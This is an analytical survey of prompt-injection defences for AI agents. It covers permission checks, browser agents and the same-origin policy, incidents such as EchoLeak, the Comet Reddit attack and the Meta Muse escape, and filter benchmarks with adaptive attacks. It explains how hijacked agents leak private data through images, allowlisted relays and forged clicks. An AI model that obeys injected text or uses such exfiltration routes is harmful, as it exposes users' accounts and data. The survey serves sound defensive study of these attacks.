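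In a harder example from Siu and colleagues, the user asks the assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe website contains an instruction to use a particular one of the user's payment cards. The user is allowed to use that card, and buying ingredients is the task. Siu and colleagues still call this a violation, because only the user should choose the card. However, the purchase would count as secure under their formula, which allows instructions from an outside source whenever the resulting action serves the user's task, so that an agent can follow a recipe. Their judgement about the card seems right, but the formula would need to separate the purchase, which the user requested, from the choice of card, which she did not leave to the website.

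### Values that nobody can list in advance

An allowlist suits the payout account because a shop has only one or two of them and they rarely change, but it suits many other arguments badly. An agent that answers enquiries from new customers has to write to addresses that no one has seen before, and an agent that researches a purchase may need to open almost any website. The operator can forbid new values and lose much of the agent's usefulness, or leave the argument unrestricted and lose the protection. The list could also be extended while the agent works, but under Mellafe Zuvic's rule a model must not do that, so a person or an ordinary program with a reliable source of its own has to decide. Siu and colleagues similarly say that written policies in general "struggle with dynamic, context-dependent authorization".

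Free text is harder to restrict, because nobody can list all the permitted contents of an email. ScopeGate checks only the arguments for which the policy lists permitted values, so it can restrict the recipient of a message but not the body.

A check on single calls can also miss harm that builds up over several calls. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent copies a sensitive file into a shared code repository and later makes the repository readable to everyone. Each step may be acceptable for the task, but together they expose the file. ScopeGate's money ceiling has the same weakness, since it applies to each payment and the published algorithm keeps no running total. An operator who wants a daily limit would have to add one.

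These problems are also a reason to consider tool gating. If the manager wants only a summary, the simplest protection is to start the assistant without a payment tool, so nobody has to decide which payments are acceptable. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, in which a tool filter reduced the success rate of targeted attacks by 88%. But someone has to know which tools a task needs before it begins, and an instruction to deal with the day's supplier mail might require nearly all of them.

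### Powers that combine

Removing a tool also achieves little if another tool can do the same thing. The manager might switch off the payment tool but leave the assistant a web browser logged in to the bank. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an agent's authority by the outcomes it can bring about, whichever tools it uses, and by who has to take part.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank that compensates a client. If the case handler has no access to payments, the bank's system cannot compensate the client. With direct access, the case handler can do it alone. If the case handler can only request a payment and a reviewer has to approve it, compensating the client takes both of them. Chen and colleagues call a group a minimal sufficient coalition if it can bring about an outcome but could not do so if any one member were removed. A member can be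 a person or a model.

Let X be the full list of outcomes under test, X_C the outcomes that are possible under configuration C, and m_C(x) the size of the smallest coalition that can bring about outcome x. Two numbers then summarise the configuration:

v = |X_C| / |X|

m̄ = ( Σ m_C(x) ) / |X_C|, with the sum over every x in X_C

The first is the share of outcomes the system can reach, and the second is the average number of participants an outcome requires.

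Chen and colleagues applied these measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. Their list has 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the assistant can produce 318 outcomes alone and needs the user's approval for another 279, so m̄ = (318 + 2 × 279) / 597 = 1.467. Some of the other results are:

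| Configuration | Outcomes within reach, of 599 | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 |

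A mode's name is a poor guide to how many outcomes it allows. OpenCode's Plan mode, meant mainly for planning, blocks the built-in file editor. But the agent can still use the command line and delegate to other agents that can too, so it can produce all 537 outcomes that Build mode allows. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Codex's Full Access mode allows only two more outcomes than the approval mode, but the assistant can produce all of them alone, compared with 53% in the approval mode, so an attacker has to mislead only one model.

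Adding more agents does not necessarily add a check. When Codex starts another assistant to help with a task, that assistant inherits the main assistant's permissions and can also act alone. Adding a reviewer raises the number of participants needed to produce an outcome only if every route to that outcome goes through the review. Chen and colleagues also found that reviews of individual commands in Codex and OpenCode could sometimes be avoided, though this had less effect where a sandbox still limited what the command could reach.

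The method measures which outcomes are possible, not how likely or harmful they are. Deleting a temporary file and reading a password file would count equally if both were on the list. The method also counts a careless reviewer as a full participant, so an average of 2.837 may overstate the real protection. But it corrects a weakness of audits like Mellafe Zuvic's, which examine one route at a time. ScopeGate's guarantee holds only if every call with real effects passes through it, and a list of reachable outcomes can be used to find the calls that bypass it.

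### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, provisionally traced the withdrawals to an engineer's compromised laptop and reported no evidence that the private keys to any wallet had leaked. On 3 November the company published a longer report, which described the involvement of one of its own AI tools in the incident.

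Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that attackers took over an engineer's work computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues who worked on Binance's wallets. One colleague's computer held a token with permission to deploy software containers. Nine days later the attackers logged on to the other colleague's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran the script that began the theft.

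Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, first says that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. But she then describes the tool helping the attackers get into two computers and the attackers using stolen credentials for the remaining steps, which is closer to Muncaster's account.

Neither journalist reports what kind of tool it was, what permissions it had or whether untrusted text steered it. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have used the tool under that employee's identity, without needing prompt injection. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that the company also hired three outside firms in November to review its security procedures.

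## Browser agents and the rule that keeps websites apart

An agent with a logged-in browser can read its user's mail, shop and make bank transfers without a separate tool for any of these. Browsers have long protected these accounts from hostile websites, but their main rule for doing so restricts websites rather than users, and a browser agent acts as the user.

### The same-origin policy

An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read or change pages from another. It also cannot read the other site's cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the example of a user with a bank's website open in one tab and an attacker's in another. The attacker's script cannot read the bank's page. The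 rule also holds if the attacker's page displays the bank's page in a frame.

The same-origin policy does not restrict the user. She can read her bank balance in one tab and type it into a form in another, because she is entitled to see both pages and presumably knows why she is copying it. A browser agent has the same freedom, since it reads pages loaded with her logins and can click and type wherever she could. If text on an attacker's page steers the agent, the agent can copy the balance into that page, even though the attacker's script never accesses the bank's page. The browser still applies the policy correctly, just as Tymshare's operating system applied its own rules correctly when the compiler overwrote the billing file.

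### Cross-site request forgery

The web had a confused deputy problem long before agents. The same-origin policy stops a page from reading another site's content, but not from sending requests to that site, since links and forms between sites are a normal part of the web. Browsers used to attach a user's cookies to every request for a site, whichever page had caused the request. A hostile page could therefore make a visitor's browser send a transfer request to her bank, and the bank would move the money because the request carried a valid cookie. In this attack, called cross-site request forgery, the browser was the deputy because it used the visitor's login on behalf of the hostile page.

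Websites fixed the problem mainly with tokens:

1. When the bank sends the user its transfer form, it includes a long random number, the token, that belongs to her session.
2. When she submits the form, her browser sends the token along with it.
3. The bank refuses any transfer that arrives without the right token.

The hostile page can still send a request, but it cannot supply the token, because the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the bank's form. In *We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents*, jeybird248 points out that this kind of browser security is structural and does not depend on recognising malicious content.

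A token shows that a request came from the bank's own form, but not who decided to fill it in. A misled agent can open the real form, which contains a valid token, and submit it, passing the bank's check. Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded that such forgery was possible with four of the agents they tested, given a working prompt injection. A better token would not help, because anything the bank puts on a page for the user is also available to an agent that controls the user's browser.

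### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested agents in seven browsers in January and February 2026, using web pages they set up on two domains. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its Agent Mode, which lets the agent operate pages itself.

| Agent | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads masked passwords | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
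| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | Only after permission to switch modes |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The agents that can do the most for a user are also the ones that cross the boundary between sites. Firefox's agent, at the other extreme, receives the text of the outer page only when the user clicks a button, so it can hardly be used to steal data, but it also can't do tasks such as booking a flight. Edge's Copilot ignored embedded pages but freely read other open tabs, which suggests that developers had not settled how the rule separating websites should apply to agents.

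Using Atlas in Agent Mode, Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated complete data theft both by an outer page from a page embedded in it and by an embedded page from the page around it. The second is more worrying because many pages with private data carry advertisements from other sites, while most sites with private data now block unknown sites from embedding them. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The test of whether agents obey a page was indeed weak, since the user's own prompt told the agent to follow the page's instructions. Even with that prompt, Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to follow them.

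But those refusals came from the models' training. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that for such agents, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. Every model in Gray Swan's contest failed to resist at least once, whereas a browser is supposed to apply the same-origin policy every time.

Some agents also mix information from different sites without any injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed the animals that a fictional Alice liked, drawing on several pages and past conversations. In the same way, an agent could remember a false telephone number for a bank from a phishing page and repeat it weeks later when the user asks for the number.

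### Brave's finding on Comet

Brave, which was developing its own browser agent, had reported this weakness in Comet to Perplexity in July 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user clicked a button to have Comet summarise a Reddit page. With no further action from her, a stranger's comment on the page led the agent to get her email address from her Perplexity account and a one-time login code from her Gmail, and to post both on Reddit. An attacker could use them to take over her Perplexity account.

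The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on Reddit from reading Gmail, but it did not apply to an agent with the user's access to every site where she was logged in. The login code failed for a similar reason. A code sent by email protects an account only if nobody but the owner can read the mailbox, and the agent could read it too.

Perplexity released a fix within two days, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. The problem appeared solved in a test on 13 August, but after publishing its findings a week later, Brave found that Comet was still not fully protected and reported the problem again. Chaikin and Sahib do not say what Perplexity changed. When the Washington researchers tested Comet about five months later, it still read embedded pages from other sites, so much of its protection still depended on the model refusing to comply. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*,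 a later account from Brave, reports that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, the browser on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner's theft later succeeded.

### Meta Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026 with much stronger isolation. Each user's agent has its own cloud computer. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming the agent might be under attack. The agent runs in a container, an isolated part of that computer, and never receives the real credentials for connected accounts. All its contact with the outside world goes through a gate called Sentinel, which the agent is not supposed to be able to override.

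On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec showed that a single malicious page could defeat this arrangement. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the page could alter a user's conversations and stored memories, and copy them to an outside server, without an approval prompt. The researchers then took control of the whole cloud computer, including saved files, stored credentials and Sentinel itself. They did this in a laboratory and did not reach other users' machines.

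*Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the result to three failures. A flaw in Muse's built-in browser let the page run code inside the container. Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests and so didn't ask for approval. A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, then let the researchers escape the container. NebuSec maintains that each of Muse's controls worked as designed, which is hard to reconcile with Sentinel's misclassification.

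The attack entered through an ordinary software flaw, so even a model that never obeyed a stranger's text would have been exposed. The same-origin policy did not apply, since the data was on the agent's own computer and not on another website. The boundary between a web page and the machine that displays it should have held. Meta was right to assume an agent under attack, and isolating each user's machine did limit the damage. But Sentinel ran on the same machine as the agent it was guarding, and Cornelißen recommends placing such a control outside that machine.

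According to NebuSec, Meta fixed all the flaws before the firm published them. Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes, and it is unclear from NebuSec's account whether anyone had accessed users' data before then.

### Google's design for Chrome

Google published its design for agents in Chrome in December 2025. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) accepts that any model that reads web pages is vulnerable to prompt injection, and describes several controls around the model.

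The control closest to the same-origin policy is a limit on the sites that a task may involve, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins. Let R be the set of origins that the agent may only read and W the set where it may also click and type. The agent can carry data from origin a to origin b only if

a ∈ R ∪ W and b ∈ W

Chrome withholds from the agent any content whose origin isn't on the permitted list, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page. The gating function receives no web content, so instructions on a hostile page can't get its origin added to the list. If Comet had worked this way, a request to summarise a Reddit page would not have given the agent access to Gmail.

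The protection depends on how well the gating function judges relevance. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome makes that judgement and how well it withstands malicious input. Google also began with a simpler version that tracked only W. When the Washington researchers tested Chrome's agent a few weeks later, they found that it met the preconditions for theft between sites, although they had no injection that worked on it.

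Even the full design can't separate content from different people on the same website. If the finance manager's assistant reads her mail in the browser, her supplier's email and her confidential correspondence come from the same origin. The limit can keep the assistant away from the bank while it summarises invoices, but it can't stop the assistant from sending the firm's order records in a reply.

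Google's second model, the User Alignment Critic, might catch that reply. It checks whether each action the main model proposes serves the user's stated goal, and it can veto those that don't. The main model plans again after a veto, and repeated failures can return control to the user. The critic receives only metadata about the action, so a web page cannot give it instructions directly. Google Cloud says the critic instantly vetoes a hijacked agent's action, but Parker describes it more modestly as one of several layers of defense.

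The critic's isolation has a cost, because it has less information with which to judge an action that looks reasonable. The main model, which has read the page, also prepares the proposal, so a hostile page may still influence the critic indirectly. And the critic is itself a language model comparing an action with a request that may be vague. (Claude Code's auto mode applies a similar check to coding agents.)

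Chrome asks the user for confirmation before certain actions. It uses a fixed list to recognise sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and asks before the agent visits one. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model never receives directly. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or hand the step to the user. The fixed list works no matter how persuasive a page is, but the last kind of confirmation depends on software recognising that an action is consequential. All of these confirmations require the user to read what she approves, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not reliably notice or act on warnings.

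A confirmation also works only if the click comes from the user. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found a flaw in the browser extension Claude for Chrome. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check whether the user had made it. Another extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this could happen silently.

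Parker reports no attack success rates for these controls, so it is hard to know how much each one helps. The limit on origins looks the most valuable because it still restricts the agent after an injection has succeeded.

### Instructions from Alibaba Cloud

Brave's demonstration and Google's design both concern attacks by malicious outsiders. In December 2026, however, a developer in China found instructions for AI agents in replies from Alibaba Cloud, whose services he was paying to use. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the instructions arrived as error messages through the company's official command-line tool, a program for managing cloud services by typed commands. They called for information that his queries did not require: his login name and email address, the location of his code, and the agent's own task, instructions and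 permitted tools.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said they were meant to distinguish suspicious traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the details only for security. The explanation is plausible, since a cloud company has good reason to investigate unusual traffic, but it is incomplete because the company blamed a high rate of requests and the developer received the message even after a single one. He did not supply the details, and no evidence has emerged that any agent did.

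A website's scripts cannot read a visitor's configuration files, but a coding agent often can. So although websites routinely collect information about their visitors' devices, the company was asking the agent for information that its own software was not permitted to collect. If an agent had complied against its user's wishes, that would have been prompt injection, whatever the company's motive.

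Alibaba Cloud has promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use. Restricting origins or network destinations would not have blocked the messages, because the user had sent his agent to Alibaba Cloud himself. The developer found that the connection's security certificate was valid, which confirmed that the messages came from the company but not that an agent should obey them.

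## EchoLeak: data leaving Microsoft 365 Copilot through permitted channels

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain confidential company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Outlook, Word and Teams, by sending an employee a single email. Limits on network destinations did not stop the data from leaving, because it went through a Microsoft service on Microsoft's own list of permitted domains. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

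Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Many accounts call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, but the data left only when she asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

### The controls the data passed

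In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack's route from Aim's report and other public material. They did not repeat the attack, and Microsoft does not publish its filters, so some details are inferences.

When the email reached Copilot, a classifier checked it for instructions aimed at an AI system. It read like an ordinary business email to the employee, so the classifier let it through. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because colleagues and suppliers routinely send each other requests.

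Copilot then searched company data to answer the employee's question. It can search her mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and a permission system checks that she is entitled to whatever it retrieves. She was entitled to this data, and the check took no account of who had written the email. Nothing in the reconstruction supports Goldman's (2025) claim, in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the attack bypassed the protections that restrict users to their own files. Aim's report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, more accurately states that users can reach only their own files, but that those files may be sensitive.

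Copilot removed links to outside websites before displaying an answer, but its filter identified links by how they were written and missed some forms. A user would still have had to click a link for it to send data. However, an answer could also include a picture, which the application fetches automatically, and that request can carry data to the server hosting the picture.

The remaining control was a content security policy, a list of domains from which a page may load material. The browser enforced it correctly and refused direct requests to the outsider's server. However, the list included a Microsoft service that fetches material from other sites on request, so the browser allowed a request to that service. The service then contacted the outsider's server, and the policy did not apply to that second connection.

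### Microsoft's fix

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very slow, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Copilot now strips certain links and pictures from incoming external content, and that organisations can stop it from using external messages in some contexts.

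Microsoft says that the flaw affected no customers. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, but he too had no evidence that anyone had attacked them. A victim would have noticed at most a picture that failed to load. But Microsoft could probably look for traces more easily than its customers could, because its own service relayed the requests.

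### Permitted destinations that pass data on

Like the browser's list, a network firewall has no information about what a permitted server will do with the data it receives. If the server forwards the data or lets outsiders read what it stores, the data can reach destinations that are not on the list. The proof in *DelegateGuard* concerns destinations that are both authorised and open to outside observation, and a firm can create such a destination without approving the outsider.

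Shared services make this kind of leak common. Willison's notes, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026), describe two examples from January 2026. The email program Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so a user's mail could be sent to a stranger's form. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect to Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker can also have an account. In both cases, the domain showed which company ran the server but not whose account received the data.

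Microsoft had another problem very like EchoLeak in June 2026. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the security firm Varonis extracted data from Copilot's enterprise search through Bing. The browser's list of permitted sites included Bing, and a Bing service fetched an outside address on request. The attack, which Varonis named SearchLeak, needed one click on a link to a real Microsoft domain, so a filter that judges links by their domain would probably have passed it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no evidence of abuse. Microsoft (2025) had said the previous July, in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, that it answers each report by protecting against the whole class of problem, including variants, but SearchLeak still worked despite being a close variant of EchoLeak.

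A firewall also can only block data that passes through it. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw from 2025, allowed ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to send a user's Gmail data to an outsider directly from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this traffic might leave no record in the user's browser or in her employer's monitoring of its computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August.

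### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Five days after EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three elements that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

Willison listed fourteen earlier cases, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a production system. According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. But when a user combines tools from several vendors, no single vendor can do this for them.

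Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It does not expect the rule to prevent an agent's own mistakes or misleading answers.

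Property C is broader than Willison's third element because it includes any change of state. This matters for the finance manager's assistant because the supplier asked for both a payment and the firm's order records. Sending the records involves all of Willison's elements. Paying the £1,200 invoice reveals no private data, so the trifecta does not cover it. The Rule of Two covers it because a bank account is a sensitive system and a payment changes its state.

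In EchoLeak, Copilot had all three elements, but a developer could easily have counted only two and might then have concluded that it satisfied the Rule of Two. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a list of its tools would have shown no obvious way for data to leave, but the data left because the application displayed pictures. Both frameworks depend on a complete inventory of outbound paths, and Willison calls the ways that a tool might send data out "almost limitless".

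Removing an element also removes useful functions:

| Element removed | Loss in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Loss for the finance manager's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Private data and sensitive systems | Answers about the company's own mail and files, which are its main purpose | Checking invoices against past orders, and paying them |
| Untrusted content | Answers that draw on messages from outside the company | Summarising the invoices at all |
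| A way to send data out or change state | Outside links and pictures in answers | Replying to suppliers and paying them |

According to teaching slides from UT Austin, a task often makes one element unavoidable, so the developer has to cut a different one. Invoices come from outsiders, so the developer can't remove untrusted content. If the manager wants only a summary, the developer can block the assistant's outbound channels without removing anything she needs. But if she also wants the assistant to settle invoices and answer questions about orders, every cut listed in the table removes something she needs.

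Meta also describes less drastic restrictions, such as an email assistant that reads mail only from trusted senders, or sends new mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Neither list would protect the order records, since the regular supplier would be on both. Checking the draft could protect them if the manager read it closely enough to notice what it contained. Restricting senders would have worked better against EchoLeak, where the email came from a stranger. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used messages from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects.

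Dividing the work into sessions preserves more of the assistant's usefulness. It could summarise the mail in a session with no way out, and then make the payments that the manager selects in a fresh session that has not read the mail. This works only if none of the supplier's text passes into the second session. (A research design called CaMeL tracks where data goes inside the agent instead.)

### Blocking outbound traffic by default

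Supporters of outbound limits can argue that EchoLeak succeeded through one badly chosen entry on an allowlist. The list blocked the direct route to the outsider's server, and a shorter list would have blocked the indirect route too. Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to design its products so that those injections do no harm. Blocking a known outbound path is a deterministic defence, so unlike a classifier, it can guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft also lets organisations label sensitive files and stop Copilot from using them, which limits what a leak could contain.

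Reddy and Gujral reach a similar view in a table comparing possible defences. They expect strict lists of permitted addresses, a relay that accepts only signed requests, or human approval to stop an automatic leak of this kind. They do not expect labelling untrusted text or restricting the format of answers to stop it. A note on the table refers to "our tests", but the paper reports no experiments, so the ratings are their own judgement. A strict list would also have to exclude any service that forwards requests, which Microsoft's list did not do.

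OpenAI built this approach into a ChatGPT feature called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced it in February 2026, along with warning labels for features that carry extra risk. By June, OpenAI was extending the mode to personal accounts. When the mode is on, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages and may not display pictures in its regular answers. Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads are unavailable. Injected text can still distort an answer, but there are far fewer ways for it to get data out.

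Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because its limits do not depend on an AI system's judgement, which an attacker could influence. He added that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against determined attempts to steal data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that the mode suits people at elevated risk, for whom the protection is worth the loss of some functions. Most users therefore keep those functions and the accompanying risk of data theft.

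Even when switched on, the mode does not affect Codex's network access, and in company-managed workspaces it does not automatically switch off connected apps. Software flaws can also defeat its restrictions. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security firm Check Point had bypassed the mode through a web page preview feature, which OpenAI then patched. Earlier that year, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a path to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had closed that path in February, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use.

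Anthropic uses a more precise rule in Claude's chat, where the tool that opens web pages may open only an exact address that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. This is stronger than a list of allowed domains, because an address that the agent did not compose cannot contain data that the agent has just read. Willison reports that Ayush Paul found in July 2026 that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

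OpenAI advises administrators not to enable actions for apps connected to ChatGPT unless they can confirm that a malicious person would not see the effects. If the firm follows this advice, its assistant cannot answer suppliers' emails, because suppliers see the replies and the firm cannot be certain that every supplier is honest.

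## Filters that scan text for hidden instructions

A text filter might let the finance manager's assistant answer suppliers safely, because it checks a message's content as well as its destination. Developers can also add a filter easily, without changing the model or its tools. But most filters are language models or smaller classifiers trained on examples, so unlike ScopeGate's fixed rules, they can misjudge a text.

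### Before the tool and after it

A filter can work on what the agent sends to a tool or on what the tool returns. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested one of each and called them firewalls. Their Minimizer removes information that the task does not need from the agent's request. Their Sanitizer removes text from the tool's output that would lead the agent away from the user's task. With both in place, a tool call runs as follows:

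1. The agent proposes a call with arguments I.
2. The Minimizer takes I, the user's task U and a description D of the tool, and produces reduced arguments I′ = F_in(I, U, D).
3. The tool runs on I′ and returns an output O.
4. The Sanitizer produces a cleaned output O′ = F_out(O, U, I′), and only O′ reaches the agent.

Both filters are general-purpose language models with a short prompt. In the supplier's case, the Minimizer should remove the order records from a reply, and the Sanitizer should remove the request for them from the email. But a manager who wants a summary of her mail may want to know what the supplier asked for, and the summary would omit this if the Sanitizer deleted the request.

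Many developers use a simpler filter called a detector, which scores each tool output. If the score passes a threshold, the software discards the output or stops the task. Detectors need much less compute than the Sanitizer, but when one flags a document, the agent loses all of it.

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Researchers often test filters on the AgentDojo benchmark. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office workspace, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent makes tool calls that change invented data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives

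(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

security cases. The attack texts sit in places that an outsider could plausibly control. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted other researchers to add stronger attacks over time, but many published results use only the fixed texts that came with the benchmark.

Each defence gets three scores:

- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
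- **Utility under attack:** the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary programs compute these scores, mainly by comparing the data before and after the agent acts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

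### Near-perfect scores on faulty tests

Bhagwatkar and colleagues obtained these results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

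The Sanitizer stopped every attack and moderately reduced utility, although a more detailed table in the paper gives a lower benign utility of 67.7%. The Minimizer helped mainly against attempts to extract data and sometimes removed information the task needed. Adding it to the Sanitizer therefore lowered utility without improving security on this test.

The paper's abstract overstates the results by reporting perfect security on four benchmarks. The Sanitizer reduced the attacks' success rate from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks to which the researchers added attacks. But 0.3% of the basic attacks still succeeded on InjecAgent, and 16.3% on Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the last figure to the benchmark, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success even if the tool does something harmless.

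They found several other faults in the benchmarks:

- Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. Without this step, the success rate against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.
- Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information that the task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have completed it. Another check failed an agent that had sent the right message if it had also sent a second one. Correcting such faults raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.
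- InjecAgent did not measure utility at all, so a filter that deleted every document would get a perfect score.

Because of these faults, Agent Security Bench made agents look easier to hijack than they were, and AgentDojo made attacks look more disruptive than they were. The attacks were also weak, which is a more serious problem for anyone choosing a filter. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues used stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the success rate rose from zero to 30% against the Sanitizer and from 8% to 75.5% against PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model.

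### Attacks revised in response to the filter

A real attacker can try something else after a failed attempt, but a fixed test set does not account for this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the majority had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

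*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. It builds on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark with more open-ended tasks, and generates attacks for each combination of agent and defence. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attack success rate against a detector called PIGuard rose from zero under a fixed attack to 28.0% under adaptive ones. It rose from 7.2% to 15.4% against a detector from the company ProtectAI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspect text as the Sanitizer does.

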